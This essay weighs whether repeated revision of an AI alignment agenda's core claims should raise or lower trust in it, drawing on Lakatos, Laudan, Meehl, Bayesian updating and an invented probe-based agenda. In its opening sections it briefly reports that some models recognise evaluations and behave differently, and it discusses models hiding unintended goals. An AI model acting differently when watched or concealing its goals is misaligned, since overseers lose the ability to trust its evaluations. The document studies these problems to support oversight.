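# Whether Frequent Revision of Core Commitments Should Raise or Lower Trust in an Alignment Agenda

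## What does it mean for an alignment agenda to revise its core?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the concern back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we should be quite sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), drawn up by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines alignment in its glossary as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. It adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour.

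Behaviour is the part people can observe, but observing it has become harder. Some recent models recognise when they are being tested and act differently. When the safety lab Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked on the test so often that Apollo concluded its own tests could not give reliable evidence of alignment. Much alignment research also concerns systems more capable than any that exist today. Researchers therefore have to commit to claims they cannot yet fully check.

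An alignment agenda is a research plan for making AI systems pursue intended goals, together with its claims about the problem and its methods. For most agendas, Arb Research's third annual review of technical AI safety lists a theory of change (how the work would make AI safer), a general approach, the standard problems the work addresses, and how bad a situation it is meant to handle. Reverse engineering, which means working out a model's internal algorithm piece by piece, is meant for the worst case, while monitoring a model's written reasoning is meant for an average one.

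An agenda's core commitments are the claims and aims without which it would be a different agenda. Its supporting assumptions link the core to tests or to practice, and they can change while the core stays the same. Several well-known agendas have changed parts of their core more than once. A funder, a regulator or a student choosing a supervisor then has to decide whether those changes count for or against the agenda.

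### Five things that can change

Plumbline is an invented alignment agenda. Its researchers worry that a future AI model could acquire and hide a goal its developers never intended. They think the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, would reveal the goal. So they train probes, small classifiers that read the activations and flag signs of such a goal. Real groups do similar work. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* gives the example of a probe meant to detect whether a model is writing secure or insecure code. Over some years, Plumbline's researchers make five changes to their agenda.

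| What changes | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Prevent an AI takeover | Make commercial AI assistants do their tasks reliably |
| Claims about the problem | The danger is a single model with a hidden goal | The danger is many models, each slightly off target, competing with one another |
| Methods | Probes that read activations | A second AI that reads the model's written reasoning |
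| Forecasts | AI that can do most of a researcher's job arrives around 2040 | It arrives around 2029 |
| Pledges | Never advise a developer to release a model that fails the probe test | Publish the test result and leave the decision to the developer |

A critic could greet any row of this table with "they've changed their minds again", and would mean something different each time.

When an agenda changes its mission, its researchers want something different, though no evidence has refuted what they said before. An outsider can easily miss the change because the word "alignment" covers both missions. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three ideals that share the name: task reliability (the system does what its users and developers want), social judiciousness (its use does not create or worsen bad social trends) and takeover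 avoidance (it does not optimise for undesirable effects in the world). They argue that these ideals can conflict. Training a model to make fewer factual errors serves task reliability, but someone who fears a takeover may object because it makes the model more competent. After such a change, a donor who funded Plumbline to prevent a takeover could end up paying for work that she thinks makes one more likely.

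When a group changes its claims about the problem, it admits that it was wrong about the world, and this bears most directly on whether its current claims are correct. The change also affects other parts of the agenda. For example, if the danger comes from competition among many slightly misaligned models, a probe designed to detect one hidden goal may find little.

Methods are easier to give up. Anthropic points out that researchers often have to train probes on artificial examples, and that such probes may then fail on what a model produces by itself. A group that drops probes for this reason has learned something about a tool. But a new method can bring in a new claim without anyone announcing it. Arb Research notes that reading a model's written reasoning helps only if that reasoning accurately reflects the computation behind it. Plumbline's researchers now rely on that assumption, which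 they did not need before.

Forecasts should change with new evidence, and one that stayed the same through ten years of AI progress would be odd. How much a change matters depends on how much of the researchers' work depended on the predicted date. Moving the date from 2040 to 2029 doesn't change the account of the danger, but it may rule out any method that needs fifteen years to mature.

Finally, a pledge is a public promise about future conduct. It is neither true nor false, and other people may have made plans based on it.

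### Three kinds of trust

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* adopts Russell Hardin's three-part formula, "A trusts B to do X." It also treats competence and willingness as separate conditions, since a person can have one without the other. For an alignment agenda, this suggests asking whether its claims are true, whether its researchers judge evidence well, and whether they will keep their promises.

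Some philosophers would reserve the word "trust" for the promises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes Katherine Hawley's view that trust differs from mere reliance because the trusted person has made a commitment. If a colleague always brings too much lunch, others can rely on the leftovers, but the colleague hasn't committed to providing them. Everyday speech is looser, and people who say they trust an agenda may mean any of the three. The difference matters because a single revision can raise one and lower another.

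Suppose Plumbline's probes detect the lies the researchers planted for practice but miss the lies a model tells unprompted. The researchers publish the failure and withdraw their claim. An outsider should then trust the claim less and, other things equal, trust the researchers' judgement more. If the researchers had promised to publish failures, the outsider should also trust their promises more.

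In *Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) asked 4,786 US adults to rate an imaginary Researcher X who had published an interesting result, and then to rate X again after learning what happened next. When X failed to reproduce the result and published the failure, respondents thought the result less likely to be true, but their rating of X's ability rose by 0.26 standard deviations and of X's ethics by 0.44. When X dismissed the failure, ability fell by 0.34 and ethics by 0.29. X got the worst ratings for moving on to other questions after publishing, even though nobody had contradicted the result. Ability then fell by 0.50 and ethics by 0.40. This last finding is relevant to judging an agenda whose researchers drop a claim without finding out what was wrong with it.

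Scientists judge one another similarly. *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (Fetterman and Sassenberg, 2015) collected data from 281 published scientists and found that admitting error about a failed result harmed a reputation less than not admitting it. Both studies measure opinion, though, and people can be wrong about who has good judgment. Ebersole and colleagues also asked about a single failure of a single result, so their survey doesn't show how people would judge a researcher's third reversal in ten years.

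### Two opposing intuitions

On one view, a record of revision is a good sign and its absence a bad one. Karl Popper argued that observation can refute a general theory but never prove it. *Critical Rationalism and Trust in Science* explains that the best science can offer, on this account, is theories that nobody has falsified yet. Someone who thinks this way wants to see some of an agenda's claims fail, because claims that never fail may never have been at risk of refutation. Alignment researchers also made many of their founding claims before there were any large language models to study, so if a group's claims from 2014 survive word for word in 2026, inattention is a much more likely explanation than extraordinary foresight.

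Revision can also keep some of what came before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* recounts Henri Poincaré's example from optics. Augustin Fresnel's equations for reflected light survived in James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, although physicists gave up the ether that Fresnel had used to explain them. William Newton-Smith argued more generally that successive theories can get closer to the truth even if they are all false, and he took the better predictions of later theories as evidence that they do.

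The opposing intuition is that a group which has often been wrong about fundamentals is probably wrong now. Philosophers of science call this the pessimistic induction. Newton-Smith, in stating the pessimistic case, asked, "For what is so special about the present?" Larry Laudan listed theories that worked well for long periods but that scientists now regard as false, including phlogiston, caloric and the ether. He guessed that there were half a dozen of these for every successful theory that still stands.

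The argument looks stronger, if anything, when applied to a single research group, because the people who hold the current claim often held the earlier ones too, with the same habits of reasoning and perhaps the same confidence. *Understanding scientific progress* classes a record of past failure as higher-order evidence, which bears on whether the ordinary evidence justifies belief at all. A persuasive case for the latest version is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, since the earlier versions had persuasive cases too. The theories Laudan cites had also made successful predictions before they were rejected, whereas many alignment claims have no such record because they concern systems that nobody has built.

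*The probabilistic no miracles argument* puts this reasoning into numbers. Let *h* be the probability, before anyone considers a theory's success, that it fits everything observable. Let *s′* be the probability that a theory which does not fit would succeed anyway. If a theory that fits is certain to succeed, then Bayes' theorem gives its probability after a success as

*h* / (*h* + *s′*(1 − *h*)).

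If *h* is 0.4 and *s′* is 0.5, a success raises the theory's probability to 0.57, so belief is reasonable. A history of failed predecessors lowers *h*, because the new theory resembles the old ones, and raises *s′*, because false theories have evidently succeeded before. If *h* is 0.2 and *s′* is 0.7 (both figures are illustrative), the same success raises the theory's probability to only 0.26.

Changing the reasons for a conclusion can also raise suspicions about motive. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Ngo (2019) reported leaving a conference having counted at least six distinct arguments for the field's importance, each of which a person could accept while rejecting the rest. He wrote that when a field's conclusions stay the same while the reasons for them change, this is a warning sign of motivated cognition, or reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants.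 He called the evidence weak and offered a reply, which he credited to Beth Barnes. People worrying about nuclear weapons in the 1930s could have feared deliberate use, an accident, a runaway chain reaction or political instability, and they would have been right to worry even though their reasons were just as mixed.

Defenders of revision can also reply that the induction leaves out any new evidence for the present theory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody would put the theory of the four humours on a par with current medicine merely because each was accepted in its time. An outsider would have to check case by case whether an agenda's latest claims have a comparable advantage over its earlier ones.

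### What belongs to the core

Both intuitions rely on a count of past revisions, and that count depends on how the core is described. The same encyclopedia entry questions where Laudan's six-to-one ratio came from, since nobody has settled how to tell one theory from the next. Alignment has the same problem on a smaller scale. Someone who takes Plumbline's core to be its mission will count one revision in the table above. Someone who also includes its claims about the problem will count two, and a critic who treats everything on the group's website as core will count five.

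Whether an alignment agenda has revised its core depends on how the core is defined, as changes in the arguments for AI risk show. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski identifies three features of the argument in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*: a focus on alignment, the assumption that AI capabilities will jump suddenly, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace later argued for concern about AI without assuming a sudden jump, but kept alignment as the source of the risk. Others also dropped the focus on alignment and pointed to misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes human values. If the core is "advanced AI deserves priority", all of these arguments keep it. If it is "the danger comes from failed alignment", Christiano and Grace kept it and the others did not. If it is all three features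 together, all of the later arguments revise it.

It is also unclear who did the revising, because a field can appear to change its views when only its membership has changed. One reader of Adamczewski's summary suggested that the group's boundaries had moved, and that people who worried about misuse were around in 2010 but weren't counted as part of the group.

Because an agenda's core can be described in different ways, defenders can retreat to a description so broad ("AI may be dangerous and research can help") that no result could have contradicted it, and critics can choose one so narrow that every new paper does. A more useful check is to ask which other claims would lose support if a given claim were dropped. In *Superintelligence*, the sudden jump supports the claims that one system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, that trial and error cannot solve alignment, and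 that an AI may behave well until it is strong enough to stop. All three would need new support without the jump, so it is core to the book's argument, though not to every concern about AI.

The check does not always give a clear answer. Arb Research summarises the case for iterative alignment, the adjustment of a model's outputs that most AI companies practise, as a chain of about a dozen assumptions. These include that deception is hard for a model without practice and that useful capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment. Giving up any one assumption might repair the agenda or end it, and careful readers could disagree about which.

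The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos called such protected commitments a "hard core" and held that researchers decide to protect them. Outsiders can hold researchers to that decision only if the researchers have written it down. Ngo asked for roughly this in 2019, when he urged research agendas to state which problem they address and which assumptions they need to succeed. But Arb Research's entry for OpenAI listed "None" under "public alignment agenda". An organisation without a public agenda has no stated core to revise, so a simple count of revisions would rank it as the most stable of all, however often its researchers have changed direction.

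## How did Lakatos separate progressive from degenerating revision?

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, argued that some revisions improve a theory while others only keep it from being abandoned. He was responding to Karl Popper, who held that scientists should state in advance what would refute a theory and give it up if that happens. Lakatos thought that good scientists had rarely done this. For example, Copernicus's theory that the earth circles the sun implied that nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts that astronomers could not detect this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published. They had accepted his theory long before then.

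If those astronomers were reasonable, Popper's rule is too strict. But without any rule, researchers could explain away every failure. Lakatos proposed judging a series of theories, which he called a research programme, by comparing each version with the one before it.

### What a programme may change

The theories in a programme share its protected hard core, which in Newtonian astronomy consists of the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. To predict what will appear in the sky, an astronomer also has to assume how many planets there are, how heavy they are, where they were last month and how the atmosphere bends their light. Lakatos called these assumptions the protective belt.

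Write *H* for the hard core, *A* for the belt and *O* for an observation that they jointly predict. When the observation fails, the logic runs:

If *H* and *A*, then *O*. Not *O*. Therefore, not both *H* and *A*.

A failed prediction shows that something is false, but logic doesn't settle whether the error is in the core hypothesis *H* or the auxiliary assumptions *A*. Lakatos thought researchers settle this by policy. They follow a negative heuristic, which tells them to leave *H* alone and look for the fault in *A*, and a positive heuristic, which is a rough plan for improving *A*. On Lakatos's account, Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed sun, although his own third law ruled out a fixed sun. He then let both bodies move round their common centre of gravity, added more planets, replaced the points with balls, and later let the planets pull on one another. Newton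 knew that the early versions were false, and he knew roughly what would replace them. Few of these revisions had anything to do with failed predictions, so a long list of revisions may only show that researchers were carrying out a plan.

Lakatos set two conditions on changes to the belt to keep this policy from becoming dogmatism. Each new version must predict something that the earlier version, its rivals and common knowledge would not have led anyone to expect, and some of those predictions must come true. A revision that meets both conditions is progressive, and one that fails either is degenerating. Lakatos required new predictions from every version, but confirmation only now and then.

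Suppose researchers on Plumbline, the invented agenda that uses probes to look for hidden goals, find that their probes missed a lie. They could reply that the model wasn't lying in the relevant sense, which would save their claim but predict nothing. They could instead reply that models compute unprompted lies in later layers than rehearsed ones, and predict that probes on those later layers will catch lies in models nobody has yet tried. This second reply also protects the core, but other people can test its prediction.

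### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s the planet Uranus had drifted from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept Newton's laws and changed the assumption about how many planets there were. Each worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle, at the Berlin observatory, found Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had predicted. Le Verrier's revision of the belt had both rescued Newton's theory and predicted where to find a new planet.

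Mercury's orbit also departed from Newtonian predictions. The point where the planet passes closest to the sun moves around the sun about 43 arcseconds per century faster than Newton's laws and the known planets imply (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1859 Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit, either a planet or a group of smaller bodies. Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor, reported seeing a dark spot cross the sun. Astronomers named the supposed planet Vulcan and searched for it during eclipses for decades, but never found it.

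The same man had made both revisions, which were of the same kind and protected the same core. Both predicted something new, and nobody could have told the good one from the bad one by inspecting the reasoning. People had to search for what each revision predicted to tell them apart.

Lakatos thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's laws when the search for Vulcan failed. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) distinguished refuting a theory from rejecting it. He wrote that even if Mercury's orbit refuted Newton's theory, only Einstein's theory made scientists reject it. That happened after 1915, when general relativity accounted for the missing 43 arcseconds without an extra planet. By this standard, researchers can be right to continue with an agenda that has failed a test, if nobody has a better one.

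The number of revisions matters little on this account. In 1913 Niels Bohr changed his model of the atom twice in quick succession. Experimenters had found lines in the light from a tube of hydrogen and helium that his model of hydrogen did not allow. Bohr answered that the helium was producing them and predicted that they would appear in a tube with no hydrogen, which they did. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler then pointed out that Bohr's predicted wavelengths were slightly off. Bohr had treated the nucleus as fixed, and when he accounted for its motion, his predictions matched the measurements.

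Years later, the formula that Bohr's followers used for the light from molecules didn't fit the data. They replaced its *m*² term with *m*(*m* + 1), which fit but explained nothing else. Lakatos took this patch as a sign that the programme was degenerating. Quantum mechanics later explained why the new term was correct. A degenerating revision can therefore be true, but it has no support beyond the facts that prompted it.

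### The charge against Marxism

Lakatos's best-known example of degeneration is Marxism. His radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973) listed four Marxist predictions that had failed: that the working class would sink into absolute poverty, that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised society, that socialist societies would have no revolutions, and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest. Marxists explained each failure. They used a theory of imperialism to explain the workers' rising living standards, and made other additions to explain the uprisings in Berlin, Budapest and Prague and the quarrel between Russia and China. Lakatos objected that they produced all of these explanations after the event. The early predictions were bold, so the programme at first met his condition on new predictions but not the one on confirmation,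 and later it met neither.

Lakatos contrasted this with the return of Halley's comet, though he exaggerated when he said Halley had calculated it "to the minute". In 1705 Edmond Halley predicted a return around the end of 1758, and the mathematician Alexis Clairaut later narrowed the date to within about a month. The comet rounded the sun in March 1759. Even without the precision Lakatos claimed, no rival account of comets could match the prediction.

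Lakatos was not a neutral judge of Marxism. He had been a communist official in Hungary before the regime held him for more than three years, mostly in a prison camp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he wanted a test that would classify Soviet Marxism as unscientific. The predictions he cited did fail, but he chose which ones represented Marxism, and a defender could have chosen others.

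Much alignment theory makes no predictions about observations yet, so Lakatos's earlier criticism of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap may be a closer comparison. Carnap set out to show how facts can make a scientific theory probable. Solving that problem raised smaller problems, which raised smaller ones still, and he ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos accepted a shift to a different problem if it was at least as interesting as the original. He called the shift degenerating if researchers ended up solving only problems they had created along the way. This test is looser than the one for physics, because people disagree about which problems are interesting.

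### When the core itself changes

These rules apply to changes in the protective belt. Lakatos identified a programme by its core, so on his account researchers who change the core have started another programme, even if they keep the same name, staff and funders. By that standard, an agenda that has revised its core three times has been four successive programmes, and an outsider has to compare each with the one it replaced.

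Lakatos's standard for such a replacement, as Allan (2016) summarises it in *Imre Lakatos*, is that the new programme must be progressing while the old one degenerates, and must also explain the old one's successes. Einstein's theory explains why Newton's laws had worked so well, because it gives almost the same results for slow bodies in weak gravity. It also accounts for Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the sun.

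Suppose that Plumbline's researchers drop the claim that the danger is one model with a hidden goal, and say instead that it is many slightly misaligned models in competition. If their probes had successfully predicted which test models would misbehave, the new account should explain why. If the old programme had no confirmed predictions, the new account has no earlier success to explain, and should be judged on whether it makes new predictions that come true. A group that replaces its core several times without a confirmed prediction has not shown that its latest core is any better than its first.

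Lakatos remarked that a hard core develops slowly, through long trial and error, so changes in a programme's early years may only mean that it is still forming. In the radio talk, he added that new programmes may need decades before their predictions start to succeed and that critics should treat them leniently. This leniency is reasonable but easy to abuse, since he did not say when it should end.

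It is also unclear how firmly scientists protect a core in practice. Allan agrees with the philosopher Alan Musgrave that not all Newtonians treated their laws as beyond refutation, since some proposed changing the law of gravitation itself. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, which would have accounted for Mercury's orbit. Allan thinks Newtonians kept the square because it made sense to them. Anything that spreads evenly from a point thins out over a sphere whose area grows with the square of the distance, and light and radiant heat behave in the same way. Hall's exponent would have fitted one planet but left the law itself unexplained. If Allan is right, a core survives because many other explanations rest on it, without anyone having to declare it beyond refutation.

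Allan adds that historians can identify a programme's core only with hindsight, as Lakatos admitted. This makes it harder to judge an agenda now.

Larry Laudan, who compiled the list of successful but false theories behind the pessimistic induction, rejected the idea of a fixed core. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) he proposed a looser unit, the research tradition, which is a set of general assumptions about what exists in a domain and how to study it. Its members treat some assumptions as untouchable, but which ones can change over time. Eighteenth-century Newtonians regarded absolute space and time as essential, but many of their nineteenth-century successors did not. Laudan made the same point about Marxism, whose supposed essence had changed considerably within fifty years. A tradition remains the same tradition because each stage keeps most of the previous one. Laudan measured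 its progress by the problems it solves, weighted by importance, minus the anomalies and conceptual difficulties it leaves.

Laudan's account fits alignment agendas better, because their researchers seldom replace everything at once. But gradual replacement makes a complete change easier to miss. If researchers replace one of five assumptions every two years, each version keeps four from the previous one, yet all five original assumptions could be gone after ten years. An outsider who follows Laudan should therefore compare the latest version with the first as well as with the one just before it.

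### What counts as a new prediction

Lakatos's test depends on novelty, and he first defined a novel fact as one that was previously unknown. Astronomers had known about Mercury's orbit for decades before 1915, so under this definition explaining it did not count in favor of Einstein's theory, even though physicists regarded the explanation as one of the theory's greatest successes.

Lakatos accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact can count as novel if researchers did not devise the programme's core to explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the change as an improvement, though one that may look ad hoc. But the amendment makes the verdict depend on what a scientist was trying to do, and Einstein did have Mercury in mind. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso used an earlier version of his theory to calculate the planet's extra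 motion and got 18 arcseconds, less than half of what they needed.

John Worrall, another of Lakatos's colleagues, argued instead that a fact cannot support a theory if researchers used that fact to build the theory or to set one of its adjustable numbers. Einstein may have hoped to explain Mercury's orbit, but general relativity had no adjustable number that he could have tuned to get 43 arcseconds per century.

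The choice of definition can change whether an alignment agenda's revision counts as progressive. Researchers already know that AI models recognise some tests and behave differently in them, so a group whose revised theory implies this gets no credit under Lakatos's first definition. It gets credit under Worrall's if the group chose its assumptions for reasons other than explaining this behaviour, but an outsider can confirm that only from a record of how the group arrived at the theory. A prediction published before the result avoids this problem, and it satisfies all three definitions if no rival theory also made it.

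### When should anyone give up?

Paul Feyerabend, a friend of Lakatos who denied that science has any fixed method, objected that Lakatos set no time limit on degeneration. A programme that has degenerated for twenty years may be about to recover, so researchers can never conclude from the test that they should abandon it.

Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not advising scientists. In the radio talk, he held that it is not dishonest to stick with a degenerating programme and try to improve it, as long as the record stays public. Elsewhere, though, he suggested that journals should refuse such a programme's papers and foundations should refuse to fund it. Feyerabend's objection applies either way. If funders act on the verdict, they may end a programme that would have recovered. If nobody acts on it, the verdict has no practical effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,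 developing Feyerabend's analogy, compares this to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them. The encyclopedia finds no developed answer in Lakatos's letters to Feyerabend and regards the problem as still open.

An example from chemistry shows how a time limit could have ended a research programme too early. In 1815 William Prout claimed that the atomic weight of every pure element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chemists measured chlorine's at about 35.5, and in 1860 the chemist Jean Stas declared the idea baseless. Half a century later physicists found that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37. Prout's followers could not have discovered this by purifying chlorine more carefully, because the two kinds behave almost identically in chemical reactions.

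In 1990 the American psychologist Paul Meehl suggested a way to decide how much rescuing a theory deserves. He thought that psychologists defended weak theories too readily, by blaming the measurements or the conditions of the experiment whenever a prediction failed. In his view a theory earns the right to that kind of defence through past predictions that would have been a strange coincidence if it had no truth in it. He offered a rough index for a single test:

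*C* = (1 − *D*/*S*) × (1 − *I*/*S*).

Here *S* is the range of results that could occur whether or not the theory is true, *I* is the range the theory allows, and *D* is how far the actual result falls outside the allowed range. If Le Verrier's theory had allowed Neptune to be anywhere in a 10-degree stretch of the 360 degrees round the sky, and the planet turned up inside it, *D* would be 0 and *C* would be 1 − 10/360, or 0.97. A prediction that Plumbline's probes will do better than chance, where chance is 50% and the score could be anything from 0 to 100%, has a *C* of only 0.5 if it comes true. The average *C* over many tests gives a crude track record.

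Meehl's proposal partly answers Feyerabend by replacing a time limit with a kind of credit. Newton's theory had enough credit by 1859 that astronomers could reasonably spend decades looking for Vulcan. Alignment agendas about systems that don't exist yet have little or none, so under this rule their researchers cannot expect others to keep accepting a claim when they blame each failure on a supporting assumption. Laudan's distinction between accepting a tradition and pursuing it makes the rule less harsh on young programmes. Acceptance should depend on the problems a tradition has solved so far, but pursuit can be reasonable if the tradition is making fast progress from a low base. A funder might therefore pay for work on a theory that she would not yet rely on.

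### How well have charges of degeneration held up?

After Lakatos's death his colleagues and students applied his test widely, including to economics, but one early application went badly. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, examined the dispute over why groups differ in average IQ scores and judged the environmental explanation to be degenerating compared with the hereditary one. In 1987 James Flynn showed that scores in fourteen countries had risen steeply between generations. Heredity could not explain such gains, because the later generations were the children and grandchildren of the earlier ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Lakatos, co-written by one of his colleagues, calls Urbach's paper something of an "own goal".

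Neural networks are a closer parallel to alignment research. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built perceptrons, simple networks that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that important kinds of perceptron cannot compute some simple functions, and they suspected that adding layers would not help much. Interest and funding declined. A critic applying Lakatos's test in 1975 would have found few new predictions and could fairly have called the programme degenerating.

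In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train networks with several layers. Interest rose and then fell again. In 2012 a neural network named AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Today's large language models are also neural networks. The core idea, that a machine can learn by adjusting connections, survived while researchers changed the number of layers and the method of training. Much of the recovery came from faster chips and larger datasets, which were developed outside the programme. A programme can stall because its core is wrong or because the tools it needs don't exist yet, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

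In the rival approach, symbolic AI, researchers tried to write knowledge and rules into programs by hand. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley who had criticised it since the 1960s, called it a degenerating research programme in the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), citing Lakatos. Its early successes were in small artificial domains, and researchers had failed to extend them to everyday common sense. His verdict has held up well. Symbolic methods remain useful in areas such as checking proofs, but the systems that now hold conversations and write software learned mostly from data. Although Dreyfus judged the record of symbolic AI correctly, he was less accurate about what would come next. In 1988 he and his brother Stuart had written that neural networks might simply be getting their own chance to fail.

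Four or five famous cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and people remember the reversals best. Still, the cases suggest treating "degenerating" as a description of a programme's recent record and only weak evidence about its future.

Writers on the AI safety forum LessWrong now also use the word "degenerating", often as a criticism. One argued in 2026 that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities, is degenerating because its supporters loosen the definition whenever their systems fall short. The writer's rival theory was that current systems cannot handle truly unfamiliar tasks, and the writer cited as confirmation leading models' scores of about 1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test built from novel puzzles. Leading models have since scored far higher on the same test, so those early scores no longer confirm the theory.

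## What does probability theory say about frequent changes of mind?

Lakatos judged a revision by what it predicted. Probability theory adds a check that an outsider can make without understanding the evidence. It needs only a record over time of someone's credences, which are degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. The check compares this record with the behavior expected of a Bayesian, an ideal reasoner who revises her credences by Bayes' theorem whenever evidence arrives. Bayesians often change their minds, but except by rare bad luck, they don't swing back and forth for long without becoming more certain.

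### Why a Bayesian cannot expect to move in a known direction

Suppose a researcher at Plumbline has a credence of 0.4 that the group's probes can detect hidden goals, and she is about to test them. She thinks they will pass with probability 0.9 if they can detect hidden goals and 0.4 if they can't, so the overall probability of a pass is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6. By Bayes' theorem, a pass would raise her credence to 0.36/0.6 = 0.6, and a failure would lower it to 0.04/0.4 = 0.1. The average of these two credences, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4, which equals her current credence.

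The same is true of any test, because

Σ P(outcome) × P(claim given outcome) = Σ P(claim and outcome) = P(claim).

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

The researcher will probably become more confident, since a pass is more likely than a failure. But a failure would lower the researcher's confidence by more than a pass would raise it, so the expected change is zero. Researchers can therefore say "we'll probably be more confident next year" without error, as long as they accept a smaller chance of becoming much less confident. If they expect to be more confident on average, they should be more confident already. Someone who has found each new AI model more worrying than the last, and fully expects the next to worry her even more, should raise her estimate of the danger today.

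A run of changes in one direction does not prove that someone has made this mistake. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. If three weeks remain and the chance of a gaffe is one-half each week, a Bayesian starts with a credence of 1/8 that he will win. If he makes no gaffe, her credence rises to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1. Every change is upward, although each week she thought a fall to zero was just as likely. Similarly, someone who thinks AI could cause a disaster in any of the next ten years should grow slightly calmer after each year without one.

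### How much movement is too much?

The economists Augenblick and Rabin used the martingale property to work out how much a credence should move. They measure belief movement as the sum of the squared changes in a credence. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*. It is highest, at 0.25, when *p* is 0.5, and zero when *p* is 0 or 1.

Suppose a credence moves from *p* to *q*. Subtracting the reduction in uncertainty from the movement gives

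(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

Before the evidence arrives, 2*p* − 1 is a fixed number and the average value of *q* is *p*. The right-hand side therefore averages zero, so expected movement equals expected reduction in uncertainty. Summing over the steps gives the same result for a whole path, whatever kind of evidence produced it.

Movement and uncertainty reduction need not match in any single case. If the Plumbline researcher's probes pass, her credence moves from 0.4 to 0.6, which is a movement of 0.04 with no reduction in uncertainty, since 0.4 × 0.6 equals 0.6 × 0.4. If the probes fail, her credence moves to 0.1, which is a movement of 0.09 with a reduction of 0.15. Weighted by the chances of a pass and a failure, both quantities average 0.06.

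Suppose one of her colleagues publishes his credence in another claim once a year, and the figures are 0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4. His movement is 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.59. His uncertainty has gone from 0.25 to 0.24, a reduction of 0.01, so he is about as unsure as when he started, even though he has changed his mind a great deal.

A single path with a total movement of 0.59 is weak evidence of bad reasoning. A Bayesian who starts at 0.5 has an expected total movement of at most 0.25, however many times she updates, because uncertainty cannot fall below zero. Total movement is never negative, so by Markov's inequality hers will reach 0.59 with a probability of at most 0.25/0.59, or about 42%.

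That 42% is a worst case that allows for every possible kind of evidence. Augenblick and Rabin also simulated a simple process in which each piece of evidence points the right way three times in four. In that simulation, only about 5% of paths moved more than 0.65. The colleague's 0.59 would be unusual in that setting, but an outsider who doesn't know what evidence he saw can rely only on the 42% bound. To reject the hypothesis that he reasons well with 95% confidence, using Markov's inequality alone, she would need a total movement of 5, or about 34 annual swings of the same average size. Augenblick and Rabin proved that a little over 2 is enough, and their numerical work suggests that the true threshold is near 1.3, which he would pass after nine swings.

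No matching test can detect too little movement in a single path. A Bayesian who watches the politician through hundreds of gaffe-free days can go from 0.5 to certainty in tiny steps, and the squares of those steps add up to almost nothing. An outsider therefore cannot show from one record with little movement that a group has ignored evidence. A normal amount of movement also doesn't show that a group is right, because the test checks only whether the changes are consistent with each other. Someone who never looks at half of the evidence, or who began with a badly mistaken credence, can still pass.

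### Dalrymple's revised estimate

An actual case from AI safety looks quite different from the colleague's zigzag. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, then a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he went from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. With the midpoint of each range, the movement is (0.45 − 0.065)² = 0.15 and the reduction in uncertainty is 0.19. His estimate moved a long way, but his uncertainty fell by more than the movement, so the movement was not excessive.

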